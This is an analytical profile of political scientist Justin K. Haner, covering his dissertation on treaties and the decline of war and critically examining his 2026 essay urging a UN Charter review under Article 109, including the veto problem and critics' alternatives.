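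Fazal also joined the dispute, in "War is Not Over", a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article she wrote with Paul Poast. Poast is one of Haner's referees, so Haner evidently knew someone who doubted that war was declining.

Haner answers that rivalry has changed form. He writes that treaties "relegate most global competition to trade wars and gray-zone conflicts". Gray-zone conflicts are hostile acts that stop short of open war, such as the botnet attack on Estonia. This is a more modest claim than saying that states have become peaceful, and it is compatible with much of what the sceptics say. But it does not explain Braumoeller's finding about escalation, because if treaties held conflicts below the level of war, clashes between states should have become less likely to turn into wars.

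### The Waltz award

In 2024 the dissertation won the Kenneth N. Waltz award, which the international security section of the American Political Science Association gives each year for the best dissertation in its field. The association's *International Security and Arms Control (Section 19)* lists the criteria as contribution to scholarship, significance for policy, rigour, and a combination of originality and power of expression. Candidates submitted the full dissertation with a summary of up to 1,000 words, and their supervisors added a short statement of support. The prize was $500 and a plaque, and the judges could decline to award it.

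The American Political Science Association (2024) lists the judges as Sumit Ganguly of Indiana University, who chaired the committee, Vandana Bhatia of Sheridan College and Erik Gartzke of the University of California, San Diego. Gartzke is known for arguing that economic development and open markets, not treaties, explain much of the peace that other scholars credit to democracy. The award is good evidence that specialists found Haner's work original and careful, but it does not settle whether treaties caused the peace.

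The American Political Science Association's *Past Awards Recipients* lists Keren Yarhi-Milo as a winner for 2010. She later became dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs.

The award is named after Waltz, who argued that wars recur because anarchy forces each state to look after its own security. In his dissertation, Haner accepts this starting point but thinks that tens of thousands of treaties have gradually made the system less anarchic. He named a 2023 conference paper on the subject, "Anarchy and What States Made of it", after a 1992 article in which Alexander Wendt, a critic of Waltz, argued that "anarchy is what states make of it".

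## Brown University and the campaign to review the UN Charter, 2024–2026

In 2024, the year his dissertation won the Waltz award, Haner joined Brown University's Watson Institute as a Postdoctoral Research Associate in International and Public Affairs. His CV gives the term as 2024 to 2026. The institute became the Watson School in July 2025.

In the spring of 2025 he taught a seminar, "World Peace and its Discontents", on the causes of war and the routes to peace. It is the only Brown course he lists. That March, he presented a paper, "Treatymaking is Peacebuilding", at the International Studies Association's convention in Chicago. It states the dissertation's claim without qualification.

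Haner's page at the Watson Institute lists his research interests as international institutions and US foreign policy, with UN reform among his narrower areas. His published and ongoing projects there include the security implications of "increasingly AI-enhanced weapons systems", but the only publication on such weapons that he lists is still the 2019 article with Garcia. He may have more research under way, but his journal articles do not give his view of the loitering munitions in Ukraine.

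Haner still described himself as a research fellow at Brown in July 2026. By November his name was missing from the Watson School's list of current fellows, *Postdoctoral and Research Fellows*, though his own website, *Justin K. Haner, Ph.D*, still gives the Brown post. There is no public record of a later academic appointment.

### The reform groups

Outside his work on the UN, Haner has been an elected member of the Town Meeting, the legislature of Walpole, Massachusetts, since 2017. His CV lists his service as running to 2027, and an earlier CV lists two years as chair of the Town Meeting's rules committee.

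Haner first spoke on world institutions in November 2021, at an expert meeting of the Young European Federalists. In December 2022 he spoke on the politics of UN reform at Tufts University's Fletcher School. On 29 January 2024 he gave a talk at Northeastern, "The Broken San Francisco Promise", about updating the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. He used the phrase "San Francisco promise" again two and a half years later for the main argument of an essay.

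In August 2024 he became a volunteer board member of the education fund of Citizens for Global Solutions, an American membership organisation founded in 1947 as the United World Federalists. *CGS Welcomes Anthony Vance to National Advisory Council* (Citizens for Global Solutions, 2024) also credited him with helping to draft the People's Pact for the Summit of the Future, a civil society statement ahead of a UN summit that September. He was active in the Coalition for the UN We Need as well. He has since left the board, judging by Citizens for Global Solutions' *Board of Directors*. Several current directors want a democratic world federation, which goes much further than anything Haner asks for in the essay.

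The third group is closest to his present argument. Campaigners launched the UN Charter Reform Coalition in Nairobi in May 2024. They relaunched it as "Article 109" in September 2025, with the former Irish president Mary Robinson as keynote speaker, as Democracy Without Borders reported in *Article 109 coalition pushes for UN Charter review in New York*. More than 40 organisations, including Oxfam International, belong to it, according to Peace Magazine's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crisies*. Under the coalition's timetable, the General Assembly would vote for a review conference in 2027 and the conference would open in 2030, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*.

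Haner also researched this question, and in November 2024 he presented a conference paper on the Summit of the Future and "the viability of invoking Article 109".

### How Article 109 works

Article 109 of the Charter allows UN members to hold a general conference to review the whole document. The Security Council has a role at two points in the process. Ten of its fifteen members are elected, and the other five (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) are permanent and can each veto its decisions.

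Calling a conference requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, or 129 of 193, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Any nine members of the Security Council must also agree. No veto applies, so nine of the ten elected members could give the Council's approval even if all five permanent members opposed it.

Each country has one vote at the conference, and two-thirds of the countries can recommend changes to the Charter. The changes take effect only when two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified them, or formally approved them under their own constitutions.

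Article 108, the usual route for single amendments, has the same ratification rule, so Article 109 makes the Charter easier to debate but no easier to change.

The article's third paragraph dates from the bargaining of 1945. If nobody had called a conference before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Security Council's members, of whom there were then eleven, would be enough to approve it.

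That session came in 1955. Ponzio (2026) recounts in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that the Assembly resolved that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time", and the Security Council concurred. A committee was to recommend a date, but it kept reporting that the time was not right. The Assembly kept agreeing, and the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

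### The unkept promise

Haner's essay of 10 July 2026 for Foreign Policy In Focus centered on this history. He wrote it in a personal capacity, with a note that the views were not necessarily those of the Article 109 Coalition or any institution. He wrote that smaller countries at the San Francisco conference of 1945 objected fiercely to the veto and signed the Charter on condition that a review within ten years would reopen the question. By his account, they were still waiting for that review 81 years later.

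The Charter's wording supports a slightly weaker version of this claim. It guaranteed a vote on whether to hold a conference, and that vote took place. Haner quotes the American delegate John Foster Dulles, who said that countries had accepted the Charter because of "a provision assuring that there would be an opportunity to review it", which is less than a guarantee of a review. Haner's complaint fits the events of 1955 better than the promise made in 1945, because in 1955 the Assembly and the Council agreed to a conference but never set a date.

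He also writes that the United States opposed an absolute veto and conceded it only because the Soviet Union would not join without it. But in a panel discussion that Peace Magazine reported in *Article 109 Coalition* (2026), Winston Langley, a retired political scientist who belongs to the coalition, accepted that the United States would probably have stayed out without the veto too. The campaign will find it harder to persuade a country to give up the veto if that country made it a condition of joining.

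Haner begins his case for acting now by reporting that 2025 had the most armed conflicts since the Second World War and that governments spent a record $2.9 trillion on their armed forces. For the number of conflicts, he links to data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that counts any conflict involving a government in which fighting kills at least 25 people in a year.

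This statistic is odd in the work of someone whose dissertation title includes "the decline of war." The two can be partly reconciled. The Uppsala count gives a small insurgency the same weight as the invasion of Ukraine, and most of the conflicts it covers are usually within states, whereas Haner's treaties are between states. He does not discuss this in the essay. He blames the veto, which he says two permanent members use to protect themselves and their allies from the consequences of illegal wars.

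The rest of the essay describes growing support for Charter review. In the six weeks before he wrote it, Romania had called for invoking Article 109, and India had raised Charter review in the Security Council. Andorra had asked candidates for Council seats whether it was time to revise the Charter, Germany had called the initiative "interesting", and Kyrgyzstan's president had told his diplomats to start considering amendments. Kazakhstan and The Gambia had endorsed Article 109 the previous September, and Brazil, India and South Africa had jointly urged a conference.

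That makes six governments that clearly want a conference, or seven with Cameroon, whose ambassador called the article "a vital pathway". The campaign needs 129. Haner also reports that 148 countries called for UN reform in September 2025, but a government can support reform, which can mean anything from a smaller budget to a new Council, without wanting to reopen the Charter. The interest he describes is real, but it would have to grow very fast for the Assembly to vote in 2027.

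### The veto at the last step

Robin Collins, a Canadian activist on the same panel as Langley, objected, "There cannot be an escape from the veto in Article 109." If any one of the five permanent members refuses to ratify a revised Charter, the old one stays in force.

Haner concedes that all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify any changes to the Charter, but argues that global opinion has changed. He quotes the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, that "the world is bigger than five", and says that the majority is tired of waiting for permission. This suggests that a majority might call a conference, but it gives little reason to think that the United States or Russia would ratify the outcome.

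The coalition argues in a fuller reply, published by the Global Governance Forum, that refusal becomes harder once most of the world has spent years agreeing on a text. This reply should not be read as Haner's own. The coalition cites Mahmoud Sharei's research on three amendments, two from 1963 and one from 1971, that enlarged the Security Council and the UN's Economic and Social Council. Some permanent members abstained or voted against them in New York, but all five later ratified them.

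So a permanent member may change its position after its first vote. But Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman (2024) point out in *How to Reform the UN Without Amending Its Charter* that the Security Council amendment of 1963 left the veto untouched. The permanent five gave up far less by accepting four more elected members than they would by losing the veto. On this evidence, a conference might well win more seats for Africa or Asia but would probably fail to change the veto, which is Haner's main complaint.

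The coalition's other precedent is the landmine treaty, which went ahead without the great powers that refused to join. That worked because a treaty binds only its members, whereas a Charter amendment cannot take effect without all five permanent members. Leaving the UN to found another organisation would be a closer parallel, but a much more drastic step.

At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, a majority of states was able to pass the summit's main document, the Pact for the Future, without Russia's support. According to Ponzio, Russia tried to amend the pact from the floor, but African states moved to take no action on the amendment and the Assembly backed them. Russia then dissociated itself from the pact, and diplomats have since argued over whether later UN texts may refer to it.

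### Reform without amendment

Hathaway and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think reformers should stop trying to amend the Charter and reinterpret it instead. In their account, a crisis shows that the UN cannot cope, and somebody proposes a new reading of the Charter. States argue about it until enough of them accept it, and repeated practice then makes it normal. They count nine such episodes, including the invention of peacekeeping.

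Two of the nine concern the veto. The Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950 lets the General Assembly call an emergency session when the Security Council fails to act. The Veto Initiative of 2022, which Liechtenstein led, requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. Both have been used over Ukraine and Gaza. Hathaway and colleagues believe that pressure from the Assembly's debates probably helped two Gaza ceasefire resolutions pass in the Council.

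They would go further and have the Assembly set automatic penalties for unlawful uses of force. A state that broke the rule could lose its seat on UN committees, then its right to speak in the annual debate, and perhaps eventually its membership. Collins also prefers this general approach. He notes that the Charter already requires Council members to abstain on some resolutions about disputes they are party to, and he would extend that duty to votes on enforcement.

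Haner does not discuss reinterpreting the Charter in the essay. The coalition argues that the UN needs both approaches, and that small reforms cannot fix a Charter that most of today's members had no part in writing. The two approaches are compatible in principle, though they compete for the same diplomats' time. Reinterpretation has the better record because states have done it. However, the Assembly can embarrass a permanent member but cannot override its veto, and the debates over Ukraine did not stop the war.

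### The risk of trying now

Douglas Roche, a former Canadian senator and disarmament ambassador, belongs to the Article 109 Coalition and shares its aims, but he thinks a conference now could wreck the UN. He told the panel that the first task is to keep the organisation from being destroyed while it is short of money and under attack from the United States. He feared that moving too fast would divide it further, and he advised keeping the Charter and building on it gradually.

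Haner's only reply to this in the essay is his general point that 81 years is long enough to wait. The coalition replies that governments have been saying the time is wrong since 1955, and that a process lasting years would end in a different political climate from the one it began in. It also argues that the present Charter stays in force until the permanent members accept a new one, so a bad conference cannot leave the world with something worse.

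The second reply addresses the risk to the Charter's text but not the risk to the organisation. Roche fears a rupture, and a great power that felt cornered could cut its funding or walk out without ratifying anything. The reply also depends on the permanent members' power to block changes, which the campaign wants to weaken. Reformers cannot easily tell small countries that pressure will overcome this power while assuring everyone else that it makes a conference safe.

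Ponzio suggests lowering the risk by settling how a conference would work before arguing about what it should change. He thinks that the Cold War and too much emphasis on the veto helped defeat the idea in the 1950s. Haner's essay takes the opposite approach, opening with the Security Council's failures and treating the veto as their cause. This may be a better way to rally the smaller countries, whose votes could call a conference, but it gives the five governments that must ratify the outcome an early reason to resist.
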